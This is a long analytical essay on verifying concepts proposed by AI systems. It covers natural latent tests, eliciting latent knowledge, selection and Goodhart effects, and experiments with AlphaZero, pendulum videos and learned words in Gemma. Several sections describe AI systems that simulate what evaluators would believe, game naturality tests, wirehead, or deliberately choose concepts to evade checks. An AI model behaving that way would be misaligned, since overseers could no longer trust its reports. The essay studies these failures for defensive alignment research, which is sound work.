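| Green or blue | Chips with dates | 1 | 0 |
| Grue or bleen | Chips with dates | 1 | 0 |

Green does better than grue on the test only when the chips have no dates. With dates, the natural latent is the colour and the date together, and either concept alone supplies half of it. Goodman pointed out the same symmetry. Grue looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would also need a date to define green, as "grue before the date and bleen after it". The checker can break the tie by leaving the date out, but she is then deciding for herself what belongs in the data.

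Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An AI system answers questions about the weather using a station's reports. Then the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. Before that, the wind and the gauge's reading were practically the same variable, so no test on the old reports could have shown which of them a concept tracked.

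The safeguard is to repeat the test on new distributions, such as other companies' models, other languages and later versions. This can expose a concept that depends on familiar conditions. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map, for instance, lost most of its accuracy when the names in the test sentences changed. But new data help only if they include conditions under which the concepts give different results. For alignment, those may be conditions that nobody can produce yet, such as a system far more capable than any that exists, or one that has good reason to think people can no longer correct it. The translation guarantee has the same limit, because it applies to one distribution that both agents accept.

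### What an evaluator would believe

A variable that tracks what people would believe can be as natural as one that tracks the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this problem well known in alignment. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the tampered cameras still show it. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict the picture so well. The researchers wanted to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

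People can train the reporter only on cases in which they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person. If the people who label the training data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies them.

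The natural latent test can favour the wrong variable too. Let X1 and X2 be two cameras that show either the diamond or an empty pedestal. In 89% of cases the diamond is there and both cameras show it. In 10% a thief has taken it and both show an empty pedestal. In the remaining 1%, a thief has taken it and altered both pictures to show it anyway. The errors, in bits, are:

| Proposed latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by each camera |
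|---|---|---|
| The diamond appears to be there | 0 | 0 |
| The diamond is there | 0.048 | 0.079 |

Both would pass with a limit of 0.1 bits, but only the appearance is an exact natural latent. If an AI system proposed the appearance under the name "the diamond is safe", the checker would find nothing in the numbers to object to. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* saw this sort of danger in the guarantees, which concern only what links X1 and X2. The commenter thought this looked like wireheading, in which an AI system manipulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

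One better sensor isn't enough to make the test favor the truth. If the checker replaces one camera with a pressure plate that the thief can't fool, both latents mediate perfectly, but the appearance still has a smaller redundancy error (0.048 bits) than the truth (0.079 bits). The truth gets a perfect score only when the thief can fool neither measurement. Christiano and colleagues also preferred not to rely on extra sensors, since a capable enough system might find plans that defeat them all.

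In 2021, the Alignment Research Center hoped to make significant progress within a year on training a "reporter" to tell people what a predictor model has worked out, but the problem has proved difficult. The center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers were harder to predict or changed more with the predictor's internal state. The center then found a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary a great deal and depend on the predictor's state, but they don't report what the predictor has worked out.

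Friedl and colleagues have since proved theorems about this worry. They compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent that does as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a method that does not favour any of the equally capable agents may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes under other conditions. These theorems cover training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so they do not apply to methods that examine its internals.

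The theorems also assume that the developers and the agent have the same set of variables, so they don't cover concepts that people lack. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

Researchers who look inside an agent can again misname what they find. They often train probes on a network's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. The same paper describes a second probe, trained to separate falsehoods that people of some era believed from those they did not. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's, which suggests that "what people believed" can be a separate variable inside a network.

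Experiments on unlabelled data suggest the same. Canavan and colleagues gave their methods political statements and asked which were true. With one exception, the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining many predictors helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has the right answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a concept that the model had no reason to favour. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and their method for finding labels without human help did no better than guessing.

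*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern correctly to an evaluator better than any it met in training, so it has the same weakness as other attempts to generalize from familiar conditions.

A checker is less likely to be misled if she doesn't name a concept at first. She can call it "type 3", list the names that might fit, and look for cases that fit some of those names but not others. For example, to tell "correct code" from "code that looks correct to an engineer", someone could plant bugs that the engineer is unlikely to find. Only the person who planted them would know the right answers. This method works wherever someone can know the truth when the usual evaluator doesn't, but for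 the hardest questions in alignment, nobody may know it.

### The best of ten thousand

An AI system can propose thousands of concepts in the time it takes a person to read one, so some can pass the test by luck. Suppose it proposes 10,000 mediocre concepts, each with a true mediation error of 0.25 bits. The checker estimates each error from samples, with a standard error of 0.05 bits. Her limit of 0.1 bits is three standard errors below the true value, so any one concept has only a 0.135% chance of passing, but about 13 of the 10,000 will pass. The lowest of 10,000 estimates is on average 3.85 standard errors below the mean, so the best-scoring concept will appear to have an error of about 0.06 bits.

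Retesting on new samples corrects this. Each of the 13 lucky concepts has a 0.135% chance of passing a second time, so there is only about a 2% chance that any of them will. The samples have to be new each time, because if the AI system sees the result and tries again, it gradually learns the quirks of the second sample as well. The checker could instead make the limit stricter to allow for the number of attempts. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below 1% across all 10,000, she would have to set the limit 4.75 standard errors below the error she wants to exclude. She would also have to know how many concepts the system tried and discarded.

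As another safeguard, the checker can give the observables, but not the concept, to a second AI system with different training and ask it to find a natural latent. Two good natural latents over the same observables must determine each other, so if the second system finds a good one that doesn't match the concept, the concept probably passed the test by luck.

Neither safeguard removes a flaw in the test itself. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is a disguised serial number, a search through 10,000 will find about ten, all with perfect scores. They will pass again on fresh data because the files still contain the serial number, and a second AI system may well find it too. This makes selection a more serious problem than bad luck. It favours concepts with convenient observables, hidden exceptions or misleading names whenever these score well, even if no one intended it. Bowkis and colleagues expect training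 on human approval to favour errors that reviewers miss in the same way.

Researchers can measure how hard a selection process pushes. Picking the best of n random candidates amounts to

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

of optimization, which is about 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning against an imperfect score could usually go to about 10 nats before the real quality began to fall. Picking the best of n reaches that level at about 60,000 candidates. The figure comes from models of human preference and may not carry over to naturality tests. Still, an automated researcher could easily run a search of that size.

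### Can a definition survive optimization?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth retells a story in which Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones. They then reward total weight and get nails like lumps of steel. An AI system rewarded for low errors on the natural latent test might similarly propose serial numbers as concepts, or traits so rare that nobody can be uncertain about them.

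Wentworth does not consider this inevitable. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio waves. If they require only that the radio signal have zero correlation with the secrets, a clever eavesdropper can use more complicated statistics. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square has zero correlation with X but still reveals whether X is 0. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information between the signal and the secrets, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secrets from the signal. Wentworth calls a definition like this a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under heavy optimization. He thinks alignment needs True Names for concepts such as goals, optimization and abstraction.

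The natural latent conditions use mutual information and entropy, so they have the kind of strength he wants. The tests that a checker can run are weaker. The generalised covariance measure, for example, tests for an average covariance, much like the engineers' first attempt. A system that optimizes against such a test could arrive at a concept that the definition would rule out but whose remaining links the test can't detect.

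A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two independent fair coins might both land heads, heads, tails and look related. Wentworth answered that engineers can still design systems with almost no information leakage, just as programmers avoid infinite loops although no general method can detect them all. The commenter replied that this works only when people know how the system is built. The commenter's point seems stronger for a concept about language models, because the checker has samples of their behaviour but little understanding of how they produce it.

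Wentworth also argued that Goodhart problems are about generalization rather than approximation. If a score is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximizing it gives a result within 2ε of the best possible, because the score is at most ε too high for the chosen option and at most ε too low for the best one. Serious trouble therefore requires a score that is badly wrong somewhere. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out serious trouble for a natural latent with a small error, because that error is an average. A concept with an error of 0.011 bits can be completely wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and a system that searches for extreme values of the concept may select exactly those cases.

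The harder objection is that nobody can tell beforehand which definition is right. Zero correlation was also a precise mathematical condition, and it may have looked adequate until someone exploited it. One supporter of Wentworth's approach conceded in the comments that the post gives no argument that alignment might be achievable by "guessing true names". Proofs alone can't settle which definition is right, because mathematicians can accept axioms and theorems that reflect nothing in reality, as *Agent foundations* observes.

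Wentworth suggests that researchers can recognise a True Name by proving, and confirming by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept. His example is force. A spring's extension is one way to measure it, and physicists trust the measure because it fits so reliably with mass and acceleration. The method is sensible, but people can apply it only after a lot of work with a concept, while the proposal for checking AI concepts requires a verdict at the start.

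By this standard, the translatability theorem makes the natural latent conditions a good candidate for the True Name of guaranteed translatability. But a person who checks a concept also wants it to be useful, correctly named and safe to rely on in new situations, and a perfectly translatable concept can lack any of these. A serial number may not be useful, the appearance of a diamond can be mislabeled "diamond", and grue can be translatable before its date but mislead after it.

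Some commenters defended True Names on more modest grounds. One argued that a precise definition shows engineers which assumptions to examine and helps them organise their work. The same commenter said that if the aim is a method that withstands unlimited optimization, "the strategy is kind of sunk". Wentworth welcomed the defence and added that a proof can rule out whole classes of unforeseen problems at once, provided its assumptions hold. A similar defence of the natural latent test is reasonable, because when a concept with a proven redundancy error misleads, the checker can at least look for the cause in the observables, the distribution or the name.

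### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

All five problems can arise without any intention to deceive. An AI system may propose a serial number because the data contain one, or mistake what people believe for the truth because its training rewarded both equally. The safeguards work against honest mistakes in the same way as controls in any science. A random mistake is unlikely to pass checks using new observables, dangerous cases, new distributions, independent derivation and attempts to tell rival names apart, because it would have to fit all of them by chance.

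A deceptive system could choose a concept because it expects the concept to pass those checks. The concept's exceptions would not fall at random, so the failure rate in ordinary samples would be a poor measure of the harm. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that if an AI system reasons with concepts that people don't share, the system can lie more easily and people have more trouble seeing its reasoning. Canavan and colleagues leave out systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to learn what they know, so their results, though already discouraging, are for an easier problem.

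The same safeguards still help, but how well they work now depends on what the proposer can predict or influence. The checker has to keep her choice of observables and test cases secret until the concept is fixed, and to use other AI systems only if they have no reason to cooperate with the proposer. Even then, the tests cover only the situations that she or her helpers thought to try. If she has serious grounds to suspect the system, she should not base a safety decision on a concept she doesn't understand, however well it scores.

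## What happened when people tested concepts made by machines?

Researchers have extracted concepts from AI systems and tested them, though mostly by criteria other than naturality. In the experiment closest to the proposal, some of the world's best chess players tried to learn concepts taken from a program that plays better than any person.

### Looking for concepts in a chess program

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack.

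They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector v, a direction in the space of activations in one layer of the network. To find v, they take a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with one that it examined and rejected. Write z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of each. They then look for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

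v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to some depth T.

The concept is therefore something more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected one. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so in practice the inequality needs a margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer possible directions.

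This method requires no labels or prior idea of what to look for, but satisfying the inequalities alone proves little. The layers have up to 16,384 dimensions, far more than the number of inequalities from one position, so a suitable v will exist for almost any position, whether or not the move reflects a general idea.

The researchers searched where they were more likely to find concepts. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers in which AlphaZero's games covered more dimensions than human games did. In layer 19, for example, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games.

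### Teachability and novelty

The first filter was teachability, or whether a learner can pick up a concept from examples and apply it to new cases. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version less than 20% of the time. The researchers trained the student to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often it found AlphaZero's top move on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

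Students that trained on prototypes learned faster than the controls. After fifty passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students that trained on random positions. This complicates the interpretation, because part of what they learned was probably general chess skill, and the prototypes may simply have been more instructive than average.

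The second filter measured novelty. The researchers rebuilt v as well as they could from k directions typical of human games, then from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and compared the squared errors:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

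A checker could run both filters without understanding any of the concepts. However, the novelty score only compares positions that arise in games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to play could count as novel.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not see. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new ones. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random. The grandmasters never received a name or an explanation for any concept. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Kim (2023) explains that not using explanation methods avoided their known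 failures.

Here are the numbers of puzzles that each grandmaster solved:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint, since the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. With that correction, the total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and went down on 2.

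In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a more advanced square, which provoked Black into a pawn push that weakened Black's king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six, with no immediate gain. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "not natural".

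### How much the chess study shows

The improvement is probably real, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. If study made no difference, and gains and losses were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 concepts with a gain or loss would show gains 5.5% of the time. The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero.

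The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the paper describes no control group of grandmasters. In the first phase, the grandmasters chose the wrong move in 39 of 52 puzzles. A player who concluded only that the natural move is usually wrong might do better on the next set without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players routinely look for surprising moves, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but a player who starts by solving 0 of 12 puzzles could still benefit a lot from a hint.

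The test with grandmasters lacked the control used with the student networks. An equivalent control would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in random positions before the final puzzles. Even the same four players could have served as their own controls if each had studied one concept and then solved puzzles from that concept and from another. A larger gain on the concept they had studied would suggest that they had learned something specific to it. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

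The score also depends on AlphaZero's moves being good, because they were used as the correct answers. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a grandmaster disputed one of these moves. This is a small worry in chess, since AlphaZero's results against other players are good evidence that its moves are strong.

The researchers could not define the concepts either. They describe the one with the queen sacrifice as using tactical ideas for long-term and defensive ends, but say that what its puzzles have in common may not be clear. Linking it to familiar concepts, such as control of space, gave only hints. So a person may be able to learn to use a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. But without a definition, nobody could confirm that the grandmaster had learned AlphaZero's concept rather than a similar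 one. According to Kim, there were also concepts that none of the experts learned.

### State variables from video

An older experiment tested machine-made concepts by prediction. The laws of physics relate state variables, the quantities that completely describe a system at one moment. Somebody has to choose those variables before discovering any law. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a program to choose them from video alone. One of their nine systems was a double pendulum, which has a second arm swinging from the end of the first. It has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm, while each video frame contains 49,152 numbers.

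The program first trains a network to compress two successive frames into a code and predict the next two frames from it. It then estimates how many variables are needed to describe the codes. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of other codes within that distance if the codes lie along a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the number of codes within a small distance r grows like r^d, where d is the number of variables. A second network then compresses each code into d numbers, which are the program's state variables.

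For the double pendulum, the program estimated 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). It rounds to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and so gave the correct answer of 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5. The rounding rule relies on a little physics, although Chen and colleagues describe their method as free of prior physical knowledge. The rule would not suit every system, since *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later related study, gives three variables for fluid flow behind a cylinder. The original program also reported 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the right answer for either.

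The variables predicted well. Chen and colleagues had the program predict far ahead by feeding its predictions back in, and checked whether software could still locate the pendulum's arms in the pictures. Versions that used 64 or 8,192 numbers soon produced blurred or empty frames, while the version that used four remained stable. The four-number version was less accurate one step ahead, so combining it with a larger version gave the best results.

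The average error per pixel, a common measure, gave an empty background a better score than a clear picture with the arms slightly out of place. People can test a concept's predictions against the world without understanding the concept, but they still have to decide which errors count.

### Four variables that nobody could name

The researchers then tried to work out what the four variables were. Two roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but none matched well.

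The familiar quantities were still present, spread across all four variables. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate them from the four variables, using measured values for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10° for each of the two angles, and 88° and 127° per second for the angular velocities. When they instead gave it four numbers from a standard statistical summary of the 64-number codes, the errors rose to about 17° for the angles, and 197° and 322° per second for the angular velocities.

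When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, wondered whether aliens might also describe the universe with different variables from ours. The natural latent theorems suggest a less dramatic explanation for this experiment. Let X1 be a short clip of the pendulum and X2 the next clip. If the camera and lighting never change, the two clips share little except the pendulum's state, and either clip is enough to work out that state. The state is then roughly a natural latent, so any two sets of variables that capture it must determine each other.

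We can't infer anything about the individual variables from this, because four numbers can be mixed reversibly in endless ways. Angle and angular velocity, for example, could be replaced by their sum and difference, which describe the pendulum just as completely. A checker who compares two restarts should therefore try to predict one whole set of variables from the other. If she matches the variables one by one, she may conclude that the program found nothing stable even though it found the same thing twice.

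A conversion between two sets of variables can also be too irregular to be useful. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* adds the requirement that the variables change smoothly over time, and describes the state space without such constraints as "highly disorganized". A naturality criterion could not have produced this improvement, because smoothness concerns only how someone writes the information down, as does the choice of scale that Regnault's thermometers left open.

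### New words for a language model

A third experiment asked an AI system to describe its concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples were ordinary questions followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", paired with answers that all shared a feature, such as flattery.

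The researchers used 700 questions with three answers each, then tested the word on 100 other questions. People had chosen the seven main concepts, which were simple. The word worked well for six of them (see the table below). It also worked about as well as an explicit instruction for four of the five concepts that were more complex, such as writing with references to islands.

Next the researchers asked Gemma what the new word meant. They had never trained it on descriptions of the word, yet it often gave sensible ones. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured the answers again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples that the word or description closes:

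(score with the word or description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

Here are the results, with the best of the single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested in the last column:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Shorter answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
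| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the word on average, but they failed badly for the habit of saying "like", which the model reproduced but did not adequately describe. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says nobody has worked out when self-description succeeds, and asks whether it gets worse for concepts that depend less on particular words. Most of the concepts alignment research lacks would be of that kind.

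### Descriptions that only machines understand

In an early trial, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained using one-sentence answers. One of its suggestions was "lack". They thought this was a failure, but asked for "a lack answer" anyway, and the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4.

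Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see no connection in meaning but the models behave as if there were one. In one way, "lack" was even the better description, since Hewitt notes that an explicit request for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. The transfer to Gemini is limited evidence that the association exists outside one family of models, because Google makes both models and may have trained them on similar data. Comparing "lack" with unrelated words in the same place would also help, because any odd request might shorten the answers.

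These synonyms show that a description can pass the test and still mislead a human reader. Someone who saw only the word "lack" and its good score would not guess that it meant brevity. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the right effect on a model, but a person may understand the same words quite differently.

Longer descriptions can also mislead. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with broken-off sentences or random characters. But "Sydney" is a coherent wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital. A model that followed the description literally might produce gibberish, and a judge that scores only wrongness could give it the top score. The checker can reduce this risk by measuring several features of the answers. If she has no score for the concept, she could measure how many bits the description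 saves when the model predicts new examples of the concept.

The researchers also trained a word for a concept that was harder to describe, using answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability. They trained it together with words for short answers and answers with numbers. They report that they could then ask for some of these three features without the others, whereas a few examples in the prompt did not reliably control the probability feature. This concept is closer to one made by a machine, since only the stronger model's probabilities define it.

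### Which criteria would work for alignment concepts?

The experiments differ in what a person has to understand and in what decides whether a concept has passed. The natural latent conditions are included for comparison:

| Criterion | What a person has to understand | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Teachability to an AI student | Nothing about the concept | AlphaZero's moves on new positions |
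| Teachability to people | How to apply the concept, though not how to define it | AlphaZero's moves on new positions |
| Prediction | Which prediction errors matter | Later frames of the video |
| Reproduction of behaviour | What to measure in the answers | Answers produced with the trained word |
| Natural latent conditions | What the observables measure | The probabilities of the observables |

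In alignment, teachability alone would be weak evidence that a concept is useful. A student could easily learn from examples to recognise *candid* models, the ones that often say "honestly", and would label new models almost perfectly, but that would not make the concept a better measure of honesty. In chess, the labels came from a program whose moves win games, so learning to agree with it was worthwhile. Kim chose chess partly because it has clear wins and losses, a rating system that identifies the best players, and an easy way to quiz them. Alignment research has no such rating, and when a proposed definition of agency disagrees with an expert's, researchers cannot play a game to find out which is better.

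Researchers could still use teachability if they tied it to tasks with known answers, such as finding the subtle mistakes that Carlsmith proposes planting in arguments. One group of reviewers could study examples of a new concept from an AI system, while a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked, studied equally good material without it. If the first group then caught more of the planted mistakes, the concept would have proved useful, even if nobody could define it. This test could not cover problems for which nobody knows the right answer.

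Prediction can also test concepts about systems that already exist. If an AI system sorts language models into types, a checker can use a model's type to forecast how often it will cheat on next month's coding tasks, then compare the forecast with the results. She should also check whether it is more accurate than a forecast that uses only familiar measures. She can't do this for a definition meant for systems that nobody has built yet. The pendulum also shows that a set of variables can predict well even if no single variable in it corresponds to a stable concept.

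Plug-in evaluation can test a concept proposed by an AI system when a model can display that concept in its behaviour. It would suit a proposed kind of evasiveness better than a proposed theory of what agents are. The test also needs examples of the concept to start from. If the AI system supplies them, the test shows only that the system's description matches its own examples.

The natural latent conditions don't need correct answers, a student or a description, which is their main advantage for conceptual research. But they don't test whether a concept helps anyone. The criteria also make different mistakes, so a checker would gain by combining them. *Candid* is easy to teach but would probably fail mediation, because two batches of a model's answers share far more than the frequency of one word. A serial number can pass both natural latent conditions, but learning the numbers of some models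 teaches a student nothing they can apply to a new one.

Kirchner's condensation experiments did not settle whether a formal criterion can identify a good concept that people lack, since their clearest success was with planted concepts. AlphaZero's concepts would be a good test case. Let X1 and X2 be two large batches of prototypes for one concept, and let Λ be the identity of the concept. The teachability results suggest that such batches have something in common, since a student that trains on some of the prototypes improves on the rest. A test of mediation would check whether the batches share anything beyond the concept. If most of the prototypes came from the same opening, for instance, a student or a grandmaster might improve by learning the opening, and the batches would remain linked even once the concept was known. Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles they gave to the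 grandmasters, but about eight distinct puzzles per concept are far too few to estimate an error in bits. They could not release AlphaZero's code or games, so a large enough test would have to come from Google DeepMind or start again with an open chess program.
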